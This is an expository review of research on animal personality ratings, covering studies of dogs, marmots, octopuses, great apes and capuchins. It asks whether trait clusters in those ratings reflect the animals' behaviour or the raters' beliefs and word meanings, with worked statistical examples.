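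Later researchers did not always find that agreement rises with acquaintance, partly because many began measuring after people already knew each other. *Agreement in personality trait ratings* followed 131 people in 29 small groups from their first week together. They rated themselves and each other on seven traits three times over six months. Agreement about emotional stability and conscientiousness rose within the first eight weeks, but agreement did not rise for any trait after that, so a study that started in the third month would have missed the increase.

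Raters can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a false stereotype. Connelly and Ones (2010) pooled 263 samples, covering 44,178 people rated by others, and used three standards of accuracy: agreement between raters, agreement with the person's self-ratings, and prediction of behavior. More frequent contact improved accuracy, but large gains required a close relationship with the person. Prediction of behavior is the most useful standard here, because people may apply a false stereotype to themselves as well, but it will not predict what they do.

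So Passini and Norman's result does not show that informed ratings are uninformative about the people rated. Their students may have held roughly correct beliefs about which traits go together, as the house guesser did. Semin and Krahé's students had not observed anyone either, yet their judgments of meaning matched the observed behavior well. Informed raters may also correctly judge where an individual falls on each factor, which strangers can only guess.

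However, the result does remove one common argument for the factors. If five factors appear whether or not raters know their subjects, then finding them in informed ratings is no evidence that people's behavior is organized in five dimensions. Evidence for that would have to come from something other than the structure of ratings.

The psychologists Daniel Weiss and Gerald Mendelsohn tested the semantic explanation in 1986 and judged it implausible as an account of how people make trait ratings and what the ratings mean. A more general reason to think it incomplete is that a rater cannot learn from the meanings of words whether Ann is more talkative than Eve. The rater has to base that judgment on something about Ann and Eve, even if it is only a smile. Similarity in meaning could therefore explain most of the correlations among traits, which are what the hypothesis is about, but none of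 the agreement about individuals.

### Dogs judged from behavior and from photographs

In human studies, two friends of a person may agree about him because he has told both of them what he is like. Researchers can rule out this problem with dogs, which can't describe themselves.

In *A Dog's Got Personality* (2003), Samuel Gosling, Virginia Kwan and Oliver John asked owners to rate their dogs on four dimensions adapted from the Big Five: energy, affection, emotional reactivity and intelligence. Another person who knew the dog also rated it. Strangers then watched the dogs take tests in a park and gave their own ratings. The owners' ratings agreed with the strangers' about as closely as comparable ratings of humans agree.

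Owners and strangers might still have agreed because both expected a terrier to be lively. To check this, Gosling and his co-workers had other people rate the dogs from photographs alone, to measure what breed and appearance suggest, and then statistically controlled for those ratings. Most of the agreement remained, so the strangers seem to have learned something from watching the dogs that a photograph did not show.

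Controlling for photograph ratings can remove too little of the stereotype. Suppose that owners and strangers both judge only by appearance, each with a weight of 0.6, so that their ratings correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If the photograph ratings measure the relevant aspects of appearance with a reliability of only 0.50, they will correlate at 0.6 × √0.50, or 0.42, with each set. Holding them constant then leaves a partial correlation of (0.36 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.22, which could be mistaken for agreement about behavior. Averaging over many photograph raters reduces this problem, but it does not help if owners have beliefs about breeds that the photograph raters lack.

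These beliefs can be strong. Scientific American's *Don't Judge a Dog By Its Coat* describes a 2013 experiment in which Jamie Fratkin and a co-author named Baker asked students to rate photographed dogs on the Big Five. They made two versions of each photograph, changing only the coat color (black or yellow) in one and only the ears (floppy or pointed) in another.

| Version of the dog | Rated higher than its counterpart on |
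|---|---|
| Yellow coat | Agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability |
| Floppy ears | Agreeableness, emotional stability |
| Pointed ears | Extraversion |

The students had no behavior to judge, so appearance alone produced these differences. It also shifted the ratings of several traits together, which is enough to create a correlation. Suppose a yellow coat raises ratings of both agreeableness and emotional stability by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), and the two ratings are otherwise unrelated. In a group of dogs that is half yellow and half black, the ratings will correlate at about 0.20. A psychologist who did not know about the coats might conclude that agreeable dogs tend to be emotionally stable.

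General liking could explain why the yellow dog scored higher on three desirable traits. It explains the effect of ear shape less well, because the floppy-eared dog scored higher on two traits but lower on extraversion, which people also usually consider desirable. The students apparently held more specific beliefs about what dogs with pointed ears are like. Ratings of altered photographs cannot show whether those beliefs are true of real dogs.

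### Marmots alone in a box

Petelle and Blumstein (2014), in *A critical evaluation of subjective ratings*, used real behavior but kept the raters' knowledge to a minimum. They put 130 wild yellow-bellied marmots, a large ground squirrel, into an empty arena about 90 centimeters across. Each animal had three minutes to explore before the researchers uncovered a mirror, in which a marmot may mistake its reflection for another marmot. Some animals took the test two or three times, for a total of 205 trials. Two undergraduates who had never watched marmots before the study rated the videos on 15 adjectives. Other people counted and timed the behavior.

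The raters agreed reliably on eight adjectives in the empty arena and nine with the mirror. The table shows their agreement on some of the adjectives, where 1 is perfect and values around 0 are no better than chance.

| Adjective | Empty arena | With mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Protective | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Solitary | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Active | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Playful | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Aggressive | 0.00 | 0.51 |
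| Cautious | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The results for "playful" and "aggressive" make sense, because an animal needs a partner to play or fight with, and the raters agreed about these traits only once the mirror seemed to provide one. The result for "solitary" is much stranger, because the raters agreed at 0.70 when the animal had no company to seek or avoid.

The raters were probably calling the stiller animals solitary. Petelle and Blumstein ran a principal components analysis on the ratings and the coded behavior together. In the empty arena, "solitary" and "protective" fell at one end of the main component, along with a large share of time spent looking around. Walking, crossing lines on the floor and rearing up to look fell at the other end. Before they started, the raters had discussed with Petelle which behaviors might belong to each adjective, and that may have helped them settle on the same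 reading. Their ratings were reliable and related to behavior, but a biologist who saw only the word "solitary" would expect them to describe the animal's social life.

The mirror test produced a component that is harder to interpret. "Confident", "playful", "active", "aggressive" and "oppositional" fell at one end, and "protective" and "solitary" at the other. None of the coded behaviors correlated with this component above 0.27. Time spent at the mirror and pawing at it formed a different component, which included few of the adjectives. Petelle and Blumstein labeled both components as sociability, although they were surprised that "playful" and "aggressive" were so weakly related to time at the mirror.

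The systematic distortion hypothesis predicts clusters like the first one, which contains trait words but no recorded behavior. Another possible explanation is that the raters, who watched whole videos, noticed things that counts of steps and scratches leave out, such as how a marmot approached the mirror. The animals themselves clearly affected the ratings, since about 41% of the variation in "playful" came from stable differences between individual marmots. But the two raters' agreement about a marmot does not show that they were seeing playfulness, or that playful marmots are also confident.

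### Novices and experts

People who work with animals for years have more evidence than a student watching a video, but they also have more time to form an opinion and stick to it. Petelle and Blumstein mention this risk and cite a 2010 study that compared ratings with coded behavior in ten Garnett's bushbabies, small nocturnal primates from Africa. The study found individual differences among the animals, but the researchers concluded that a rater's experience with an animal heavily influences the ratings. With only ten animals, it is much easier to show that experience matters than to establish a factor structure.

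Experience seems to increase agreement. Petelle and Blumstein describe a study of 12 Japanese macaques in which one set of raters watched the animals for two hours a day for up to a month, and another for up to an hour a day over five days. The first set agreed more, although agreement in the second was still high. Agreement also depends on the trait, as it does when people are rated. *What are we measuring?* (Munch, Wapstra and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of captive chimpanzees in which raters agreed well about dominance and playfulness but poorly about deceptiveness and trust, which are harder to see.

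Munch and colleagues compared how six students and a handler with over 20 years of professional experience rated videos of 38 Labrador retrievers in an Australian detector dog program. Since every dog was a Labrador, beliefs about breeds could not have produced the differences between the dogs' ratings. The students had no professional experience with dogs, but they had owned dogs for 17 years on average, and they trained for about two hours until they matched the program's trainers on at least 70% of ratings.

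Dogs aged three and six months took one set of tests, and dogs aged nine and twelve months took another. The students' agreement with each other was 0.86 for both sets, but their agreement with the expert was 0.81 for the younger dogs and only 0.47 for the older ones. Munch and colleagues concluded that novices agree among themselves but not always with experts. That would be a good example of a shared belief that differs from informed judgment.

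But 0.86 is the reliability of the average of six students, while 0.47 is the typical correlation between one student and the expert. An average of six people's ratings is more reliable than one person's. For *k* raters whose average has a reliability of *R*, the agreement between single raters is *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*). Here that gives 0.86 / (6 − 5 × 0.86), or 0.51, which is barely above 0.47. The middle column below shows the result of the same conversion for each rating of the older dogs.

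| Rating of the older dogs | One student with another | One student with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Investigative search | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Hunt drive | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Eagerness to retrieve | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Level of independence | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Recovery of the towel | 0.32 | 0.30 |

On four of the five ratings, a student agreed with the expert about as well as with another student. Only "eagerness to retrieve" shows the pattern that Munch and colleagues describe. The students may have shared an idea of what an eager dog looks like that the expert did not hold. Even that pattern is uncertain, because the older group contained only 22 dogs. The two columns also differ slightly in method. If one student scores all the dogs higher than another does, this lowers the figure for agreement between students, but a difference of that kind does not affect the correlations with the expert.

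The lower agreement about older dogs probably has more to do with the tests than with the dogs' ages. Munch and colleagues cite an earlier study that used the same set of tests at all four ages and found agreement between novices and experts of roughly 0.54 to 0.66 at each age. The expert's ratings may not be accurate, either. He also rated the dogs from an overall impression, and nobody compared his ratings or the students' with counts of what the dogs did.

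### The missing comparison of factors

None of these animal studies repeats Passini and Norman's comparison. Fratkin and Baker measured stereotypes about appearance. Munch and colleagues measured agreement, and Gosling, Kwan and John measured agreement and accuracy. Petelle and Blumstein extracted components, but combined strangers' ratings with coded behavior and had no ratings from people who knew the marmots.

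A direct test would need two groups to rate animals on the same trait words. Keepers could rate the animals in a colony they know, while people who have never seen the colony rate the same animals from photographs or rate imagined animals. If the two groups' ratings produced different factors, the keepers' factors would have to come from something besides general beliefs about animals and words, such as the animals themselves or ideas that keepers share. If the factors were the same, such beliefs would be enough to produce them, and researchers would need coded behavior to find out whether the beliefs are true.

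## Trait structure in coded animal behavior

An observer can count bites or time grooming without judging whether an animal is friendly. If the recorded behaviors cluster in the same way as trait ratings, raters cannot simply have invented the clusters from the meanings of words. Gosling and Vazire (2002) used this argument to defend personality ratings of animals in *Are we barking up the right tree?*.

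They adopted three criteria that the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and David Funder had set out for human personality in 1988. Independent observers must agree about an individual, their ratings must predict behavior and other outcomes, and the ratings must reflect the individuals themselves rather than the observers' implicit personality theories. Agreement about animals averaged 0.52 across 21 studies, about the same as for humans, although in one study of chimpanzees it ranged from 0.10 for "erratic" to 0.61 for "dominant". But observers who agree about each animal can still be wrong about which traits go together.

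Ratings of animals often produce dimensions like those found in humans, so Gosling and Vazire considered whether observers were "filling in the blanks" from their knowledge of human personality. They doubted this for three reasons. Coded behavior also forms factors, these factors resemble the ones found in ratings wherever the two can be compared, and the factors found in ratings differ between species. They concluded provisionally that animal ratings meet the criterion of reflecting the animals' own attributes, not just observers' ideas about personality.

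Their modest conclusion is that the structure of ratings depends "at least in part" on real attributes of the animals. This would be true even if raters exaggerated a real cluster. Clusters in coded behavior therefore count against the strong version of the systematic distortion hypothesis, on which trait clusters are mostly fiction, but not against the weak version.

### Chimpanzee acts that occur together

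Gosling and Vazire's first example comes from the Dutch biologist Jan van Hooff's observations of a group of semi-captive chimpanzees. In *A component analysis of the structure of the social behaviour* (1970), van Hooff reduced the group's 53 most common social acts to five independent components, which he interpreted as motivations. Gosling and Vazire describe two factors from his longer 1973 account. Social play included "pull limb", "grasp and poke" and "gymnastics" (swinging, dangling and somersaults). Affinity included touching, grooming and embracing.

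Parr, Cohen and de Waal (2005), in *Influence of Social Context on the Use of Blended and Graded Facial Displays*, explain how he obtained such factors. He tabulated how often acts occurred together in sequences, adjusted those frequencies for chance, and factor-analyzed the result. He presumed that acts which often occurred in the same sequences had a common motivation.

On this description, the correlations differ in kind from those in a trait rating study. Suppose ten chimpanzees behaved exactly alike, each playing for an hour every morning and grooming for an hour every afternoon. Limb-pulling and somersaults would occur together in the mornings, and touching and grooming in the afternoons. The analysis would therefore find a play factor and an affinity factor, even though no chimpanzee was more playful or more affectionate than another.

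The two kinds of correlation can also differ. A chimpanzee seldom turns somersaults while grooming, so these acts fall under different factors in an analysis of sequences. But the chimpanzees that groom most might also turn the most somersaults, in which case an analysis of individuals would put both acts under one factor.

Van der Heijden, de Vries and van Hooff (1990) explain that researchers use analyses like van Hooff's to group acts into a shorter list of categories for describing complex social interactions. His factors show that chimpanzee behavior has a structure that nobody derived from trait ratings. They are weak evidence that chimpanzees who do more of one thing also do more of another, because the method is not well suited to testing that.

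Van den Bos and de Vries (1996) recorded how often cats in three confined groups directed each of 14 friendly or hostile acts at each other, and correlated the acts across pairs of cats. They found five factors in each group and interpreted them as types of relationship. These factors do not describe individual cats either, because the same cat can groom a companion and stare at a rival. The acts belonging to each factor differed somewhat between the groups, although four clusters were recognizable in all three.

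### Seventy-three young octopuses

A study of octopuses comes closer to what Gosling and Vazire needed, because it correlated acts across individuals. In *Early temperamental traits in an octopus (Octopus bimaculoides)*, Sinn, Perrin and colleagues (2001) observed 73 octopuses in their third week of life and counted how often each performed particular acts. Four principal components of these counts together explained 53% of the variance.

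| Component | Some of the acts |
|---|---|
| Active engagement | Touching the stimulus, crawling, changing color, jetting or swimming |
| Arousal/readiness | Moving the head, changes in breathing |
| Aggression | Grabbing a brush, pulling it, changing posture |
| Avoidance/disinterest | Shrinking, changes in the papillae (small projections on the skin) |

Octopuses that crawled a lot also tended to touch things a lot. Observers recorded the two acts separately, so raters filling in what they couldn't remember cannot explain these components. This is good evidence for the narrow claim that distinct behaviors can cluster across individual animals.

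Some of the clustering may still come from the list of acts itself. An octopus has to grab a brush to pull it, so "grab brush" and "pull brush" would correlate even if octopuses did not differ in aggression. The component names are also open to dispute. Octopuses jet to escape as well as to move around, so another biologist might have interpreted the component with jetting and color changes as alarm instead of active engagement.

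Gosling and Vazire note that all the components except arousal parallel earlier research on octopuses by Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson, and take this as a sign that the patterns are robust. But Mather and Anderson also co-authored the new study, so they may have brought the same ideas about which acts to record and what to call the results. Sinn and his co-workers extracted the components from the third week only. When they followed 37 octopuses over the first nine weeks of life, they found significant changes in the animals' scores.

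The larger problem is that the study included no trait ratings, so it cannot show whether a keeper who called an octopus both "aggressive" and "bold" would have been right to connect the two traits.

### Humans choose the acts

Recording acts avoids trait words, but someone still has to choose the acts and decide how to categorize them. In a study of 19 chimpanzees, Parr and colleagues defined play as wrestling, tickling or chasing "in nonagonistic ways". If the partner responded as if to an attack, the observer recorded rough play instead. For threats such as lunging and arm-waving, they considered the recipient's response the best defining feature. Observers who follow these definitions have to interpret a social exchange as well as record movements.

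Their list also contained a rule of precedence. When a chimpanzee's flight led to a chase of more than two meters, the observer recorded threatening behavior rather than fleeing. Such rules keep records simple, but as Romer and Revelle argued about human studies, recording an act under only one category lowers the correlations between related categories.

The choice of items also affects how many factors appear. Uher and Asendorpf (2008), in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, illustrate this with ratings of chimpanzees. A list of adjectives first drawn up for rhesus macaques produced three factors: confident, excitable and sociable. A list based on a human Big Five questionnaire repeatedly produced six factors in the same species, including counterparts of those three.

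Lists of acts have the same weakness. If an observer records ten kinds of attack and one kind of grooming, the analysis can easily find an aggression factor but not a grooming factor, which would require several measures of grooming. Researchers who already expect to find sociability and aggression are likely to record acts that fit those traits, and later to recognize the traits in the results. This makes it hard to evaluate Gosling and Vazire's observation that coded and rated factors look alike. Petelle and Blumstein gave the name "sociability" to two different components in the same marmots, so a shared name does not guarantee a shared pattern of correlations.

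### Twenty apes measured three ways

Uher and Asendorpf tried to reduce the influence of human trait words by starting from what apes do. They searched biological publications for the common behaviors of great apes and the situations in which these occur, and combined the two into possible traits. For example, they classed noticing an unfamiliar object as vigilance, examining it as curiosity, and fleeing from it as anxiousness. The procedure produced 19 traits, including some that human personality models hardly cover, such as food orientation. Humans still decided which behaviors belonged together, but they did so before seeing any ratings.

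The subjects were 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo, five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. The researchers took 76 measures of behavior from 14 tests and two kinds of observation of the social groups. In one test, an experimenter in a mask silently offered food with gloved hands. In another, a foreign news program suddenly started playing. The researchers repeated most of the tests four to six times and combined the measures for each trait.

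Ten keepers, most of whom did not see the tests, rated the apes they knew on 17 of the traits in two formats. Adjective items used a trait word, such as "is very curious". Behavior items described an act without a trait adjective, such as often touching new objects for a long time. The table shows how closely the three methods agreed about which apes scored high on a trait.

| Trait | Adjective with behavior item | Measured behavior with behavior item | Measured behavior with adjective |
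|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness to youngsters | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Dominance | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gregariousness | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Vigilance | 0.69 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Friendliness to other apes | 0.00 | 0.63 | −0.06 |
| Average of 17 traits | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

On average, the keepers' ratings clearly reflected the apes' behavior, and the behavior items reflected it better than the adjectives did. This fits Semin and Greenslade's view that verbs stay closer to what people observe. But the behavior items had two advantages in this comparison. Uher and Asendorpf wrote them to correspond to acts they were measuring, and most traits had two behavior items but only one adjective. An average of two answers is usually more reliable than one.

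The adjectives may also have covered a wider range of behavior than the tests did. Uher and Asendorpf point out that "curious" refers to many acts in many situations, so a keeper could be right about an ape's curiosity even if the ape ignored the colored food in the experiment. They do not think this explains the whole difference, because an earlier study of humans had found that verbs were closer to behavior than adjectives even when both were equally broad.

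The strangest result is that apes whom the keepers called friendly to their companions did not groom them or sit in contact with them more than other apes did, either in the measurements or in the keepers' own descriptions. The keepers evidently had something else in mind, but it is unclear from the word "friendly" alone what they meant. A researcher who compared "friendly" with grooming would conclude that the keepers were wrong, when they may have been judging a different quality.

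Uher and Asendorpf also examined how keepers might arrive at an adjective rating. Seven traits had correlations strong enough for this analysis. In six of them, the relation between adjective ratings and measured behavior disappeared once keepers' ratings on the behavior items were held constant. Uher and Asendorpf inferred that keepers first estimate how often an ape performs particular acts and then base the adjective rating on those estimates. The correlations are compatible with that order but cannot establish it. The same keepers answered both sets of items in one sitting, and their general impressions of an ape could have influenced all their answers.

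Keepers agreed more about traits that were easier to observe at the zoo, with correlations of 0.63 for adjectives and 0.67 for behavior items. Uher and Asendorpf reasonably take this as evidence that the ratings do more than repeat the keepers' implicit theories. But this evidence concerns agreement about individual apes, not the correlations among traits.

### Accurate ratings with the wrong correlations

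The ape study measured how well each rating predicted a matching behavior. The systematic distortion hypothesis instead concerns whether the correlations among the ratings match the correlations among the behaviors. The two sets of correlations can differ even when each rating predicts its matching behavior well.

For example, suppose that play and grooming are uncorrelated across a group of apes. Ratings of "playful" correlate with measured play at 0.56, the average for behavior items in Leipzig, and ratings of "friendly" correlate with measured grooming, also at 0.56. Neither rating correlates with the other behavior. Measured behavior then accounts for 31% (0.56²) of the variance in each rating. If the other 69% in both ratings comes from the keeper's overall impression of the ape, "playful" and "friendly" will correlate at 0.69, even though play and grooming are uncorrelated.

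In general, if both ratings correlate with their own behavior at *v*, this false correlation can be as high as 1 − *v*².

| Correlation of each rating with its own behavior | Highest possible correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.35 (average for adjectives in Leipzig) | 0.88 |
| 0.56 (average for behavior items in Leipzig) | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 |

Even ratings that predict behavior well by the standards of psychology could therefore contain a largely fictitious cluster. These are upper limits. The published correlations cannot rule out that the Leipzig keepers produced such clusters, but they do not indicate that the keepers did.

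Most of the evidence that Gosling and Vazire present for the validity of animal ratings is also about single traits. Zookeepers' ratings of fearfulness predicted how long rhinoceroses took to approach a new object. Rhesus macaques that observers rated as sociable had a stronger immune response to a virus related to HIV, and the observers could not have seen that response. These results are good reasons to believe that the ratings contain information about the animals, but they don't show how traits are related to each other, such as whether fearful rhinoceroses are also less playful.

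In a study of cheetahs, keepers rated those that had not bred as more "tense" and "fearful" than those that had, but the two groups did not differ on other traits. This is evidence against a single favorable or unfavorable impression behind all the ratings, since that would have affected the other traits as well. But it does not rule out an effect of word meaning, because "tense" and "fearful" are close in meaning, and a keeper who noticed only the tenseness and assumed the fear would have produced the same result.

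### Capuchin monkeys and the case against ratings

Jana Uher later became much more critical of ratings. *Observations versus assessments of personality* (Uher and Visalberghi, 2016) collected ratings of 150 capuchin monkeys from 49 people at nine research institutions. It compared ratings with behavior mainly in one colony in Rome, which had 28 monkeys and 13 raters. Monkeys that took part in every part of the study were recorded for about 31 hours each within 60 days, which yielded 146 measures of behavior for 20 traits.

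The researchers report substantial biases in the ratings and attribute them to stereotypes, to the way people form impressions, and to differences in how raters understood the same item. To study these differences directly, they asked six of the raters a year later to describe how a monkey typically behaves if it is, for instance, more physically active than others. Raters who connect different acts with the same word can give a monkey the same score without rating the same behavior.

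Stereotypes differ from systematic distortion. If raters believe that old monkeys are calm and unsociable, their ratings of activity and sociability could correlate even if the two words were unrelated in meaning. Beliefs about coat color can have the same effect on ratings of dogs. To attribute such a correlation to the meaning of the words, researchers would have to compare it with how similar people judge the words to be.

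Uher and Visalberghi also argue that ratings are not scientific measurements. In their view, a measurement must specify exactly which events it covers and compare them with a fixed standard. A rating of "often" does neither, unlike a count of twelve grooming bouts per hour, because the rater does not say which acts, days or other monkeys the rating refers to. This argument rests on a definition of measurement, so it would apply even to ratings that predicted behavior perfectly. It explains how ratings can go wrong but does not show how inaccurate they are.

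The Rome study weakens two older defenses of ratings. Gosling and Vazire recall that psychologists answered Mischel's critique partly by arguing that single acts are unreliable measures and that researchers should combine many of them. Uher and Visalberghi did this by combining the results of repeated tests and observations for each trait. The second defense is that raters may know things that a few weeks of recording miss. Raters in the study had known their monkeys for nearly four years on average, but they were asked how the monkeys were behaving at the time, so knowing how a monkey behaved three years earlier could make their answers worse.

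In a related finding from Leipzig, keepers' ratings of individual apes were more stable over about five weeks than the apes' measured behavior, with average correlations of 0.88 for the ratings and 0.78 for the behavior. The keepers may have averaged out daily fluctuations that affected the tests, or they may have repeated their earlier opinions without noticing that an ape had changed.

### Comparing the matrices

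Uher and Visalberghi applied factor analysis to the ratings and compared ratings with behavior one trait at a time. Uher and Asendorpf also made the comparison trait by trait, noting that 20 apes were too few for a factor analysis. Gosling and Vazire did not compare matrices. They relied on a review that had found similar factors in separate studies, generally of different animals.

Chance makes that sort of comparison unreliable when samples are small. For example, the true correlations among a species' behaviors might vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.20. In a sample of 20 animals, chance typically moves each observed correlation by about 0.23. Even if ratings of other animals reproduced the true pattern perfectly, their expected matrix correlation with the behavior of these 20 would be 0.20 / √(0.20² + 0.23²), or about 0.66. With 73 animals, it would be about 0.86.

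Chance correlations between traits matter less when ratings and behavior come from the same animals. If the most playful of the 20 apes in Leipzig also happened to be the greediest, accurate keepers would have rated them as both, and the correlation would appear in both the ratings and the behavior. The two correlation matrices can also be compared without extracting factors. The study's 17 traits form 136 pairs, and each pair's correlation in the ratings could be compared with its correlation in measured behavior. If people then judged how similar the 17 adjectives are in meaning, researchers would have all three kinds of matrix that Shweder and D'Andrade used.

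The result would need cautious interpretation. With only 20 apes, errors in the ratings also correlate by chance, which would lower the match with behavior. Most of the keepers rated only one or two of the four species, so a keeper who tends to give high scores could raise a whole species' ratings on every trait and add positive correlations among the traits.

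## Separating raters' beliefs from animals' traits

Comparing ratings with coded behavior takes many hours of recording, so the psychologist Alexander Weiss and his co-workers looked for a test that needs only the ratings. When several people rate the same apes, a researcher can separate differences between apes from differences between raters and see which produce the trait clusters.

### Chimpanzees rated on human trait words

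The clusters they wanted to test come from a 1997 study by James King and A. J. Figueredo, in which keepers, volunteers and researchers rated 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives. *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire* (Weiss, 2017) describes the study in detail. King took 41 of the adjectives from Lewis Goldberg's published list for the human Big Five, choosing words that also made sense for chimpanzees, and added "clumsy" and "autistic". He defined each adjective in one to three sentences about chimpanzee behavior. A "fearful" chimpanzee, for example, reacted excessively to real or imagined threats, such as by screaming, grimacing or running away.

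The ratings produced six factors. King and Figueredo called the largest one dominance, because it combined traits related to success in competition. The other five loosely resembled the human Big Five. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* (Weiss, 2026) quotes King and Figueredo's observation that nine adjectives belonged mainly to a different factor than they do in humans.

Chimpanzees may vary along dimensions similar to ours, or the raters may have applied their ideas about people to chimpanzees, which critics call anthropomorphic projection. In either case, a list of words taken from human personality research makes it easier to find factors that resemble human ones.

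### Subtracting the raters, then the animals

Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues (2012), in *All too human*, tried to determine which of these explanations applies to ratings of chimpanzees and orangutans. Yirka (2012), in *New research suggests apes have human-like personalities*, reports that 230 volunteers at zoos and research centers in several countries rated the apes from 1 to 7 on forty or fifty items.

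Weiss and his co-workers first removed differences between the raters' average scores, both overall and on particular items. This corrects for a keeper who gives every ape high scores or considers all apes impulsive. The factors in the adjusted ratings matched those from earlier studies.

Weiss and colleagues then removed the differences between animals instead, by subtracting each ape's average rating on each item. This left only the raters' disagreements about each ape. If a keeper rates an orangutan as both more curious and more playful than her colleagues do, she may be inferring one trait from the other. If such inferences had produced the published factors, the same factors should appear in the disagreements, but the researchers found a different set.

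Finally, they used multilevel factor analysis, which extracts factors from the differences among animals within each rater's scores and lets the differences between raters correlate freely. These factors were again similar to the published ones.

An invented example with two raters and four animals shows what these steps can detect. Each cell gives the "curious" score, then the "playful" score.

| Animal | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average | Rater 1 minus average |
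|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| B | 4, 2 | 6, 4 | 5, 3 | −1, −1 |
| C | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 3, 5 | −1, −1 |
| D | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Across all eight ratings, "curious" and "playful" correlate at 0.50. The animals' averages correlate at 0, since one of the two animals with high averages for curiosity has a high average for playfulness and the other has a low one. The overall correlation is therefore not evidence that curious animals tend to be playful. The raters' deviations from those averages correlate at 1.0. (Rater 2's deviations are rater 1's with the signs reversed.) Whenever a rater finds an animal more curious than the other rater does, that rater also finds it more playful by the same amount. Half of the variation in each trait lies between the animals' averages and half in the deviations, so the overall correlation is halfway between 0 and 1.0.

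Subtracting each rater's average would not have revealed this. Both raters average 4 on both traits, so the correlation would stay at 0.50. Multilevel factor analysis would not reveal it either, because the two traits also correlate at 0.50 within each rater's scores. Both methods correct for a different problem: some raters are more generous than others. If rater 1 had given one point more on everything and rater 2 one point less, the overall correlation would have risen to 0.67, and subtracting each rater's average would have brought it back to 0.50.

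The analysis of disagreements is therefore the most informative of the three, and it is good evidence that raters' private impressions of individual apes did not create the published factors. However, the disagreements also reflect raters' general habits, such as a tendency to give high scores, which can change which factors appear. These habits could mask some private inference from one trait to another.

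Weiss and colleagues concluded that genetic and evolutionary relatedness best explains why ape and human personalities look alike. These analyses alone can't establish that. Even if the factors entirely reflect the apes' traits rather than the raters' beliefs, showing that apes and humans inherited them from a common ancestor requires a separate argument.

### When all the raters hold the same belief

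The method detects a belief only if raters differ in how they apply it. Suppose the four animals have the true scores shown below. Both raters judge curiosity correctly but have seen little play. Because they believe curious animals are playful, they each rate an animal's playfulness as the average of its true scores for the two traits.

| Animal | True curiosity | True playfulness | Both raters on "curious" | Both raters on "playful" |
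|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two traits are unrelated in the animals but correlate at 0.71 in the ratings. Because the raters agree perfectly, there are no disagreements to analyze, and the animals' average ratings contain the whole false correlation, which the method would attribute to the animals. A weaker belief would have a smaller effect but be just as hard to detect. If the raters gave curiosity a weight of only one quarter when judging playfulness, the correlation would still be 0.32. Averaging over more raters would not help, as Berman and Kenny objected.

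Weiss and colleagues recommend combining their analyses with other checks: agreement between raters, stability over time, and correlations between the ratings and outside variables. The raters in this example would do well on the first two, since they agree perfectly and would presumably give the same scores a year later. They would probably do well on the third too. Their "playful" scores contain real information about both curiosity and play, so a factor that combines the two traits would predict anything that either predicts.

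This makes much of the outside evidence less decisive. In 145 chimpanzees, Weiss found that dominance was heritable and that sharing a zoo did not seem to explain any of the variation in personality. Chimpanzees that raters consider conscientious work longer on touchscreen learning tasks and drop out less often. *Great Ape Origins of Personality Maturation and Sex Differences* (Weiss and King, 2015) examined how personality varies with age and sex in orangutans and chimpanzees, and in his chapter Weiss describes such differences in apes as similar to those in humans. But if curiosity is heritable and raters infer playfulness from it, their ratings of playfulness will also be heritable, and so will the factor. Age differences may also arise because raters expect old apes to be calm.

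The raters' culture appears to have little influence on the factors found in chimpanzees, according to Weiss (2017) in *A Human Model for Primate Personality*. This makes it less likely that beliefs peculiar to one country produced the factors, but it does not rule out beliefs that people hold everywhere, or beliefs that keepers and primatologists pick up from the same books and colleagues. *Personality trait structures across three species of Macaca* says that raters might bring cultural ideas into their scores and that standardized training should reduce the problem. One trainer taught all the raters in that study. Such training should make raters more consistent, but it can also give them all the same mistaken idea about which behaviors belong together.

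To detect a belief that raters share, researchers need evidence unaffected by that belief, such as the coded behavior of the same animals. Weiss also relies on a comparison between species.

### Nearly the same words, different factors

Weiss studied orangutans with the chimpanzee questionnaire, adding only "anxious", "vulnerable", "cool", "curious" and "conventional". If words had fixed meanings and similarity in meaning alone produced the correlations, the two species should have had nearly the same factors. The table compares the orangutan results with King and Figueredo's chimpanzee results.

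| Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Dominance |
| Extraversion | Extraversion |
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness |
| Neuroticism (low emotional stability) | Neuroticism |
| Conscientiousness | Intellect, which combines parts of conscientiousness and openness |
| Openness | (also part of intellect) |

Yirka gives orangutans only three dimensions, probably because he counted just those that closely match human ones.

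Weiss regards such differences between related species as evidence that the factors do not come from word similarity, implicit personality theories or anthropomorphic projection. The argument works against fixed word meanings, because if "persistent" and "inventive" are equally close in meaning whichever ape a keeper is rating, their meaning cannot explain why the two traits would go together in one species but not in the other. It is much weaker against implicit theories, since people can hold different theories about different species. A keeper who thinks of orangutans as solitary and thoughtful and of chimpanzees as sociable and political may connect the same traits differently in the two species without having noticed any such difference in the animals.

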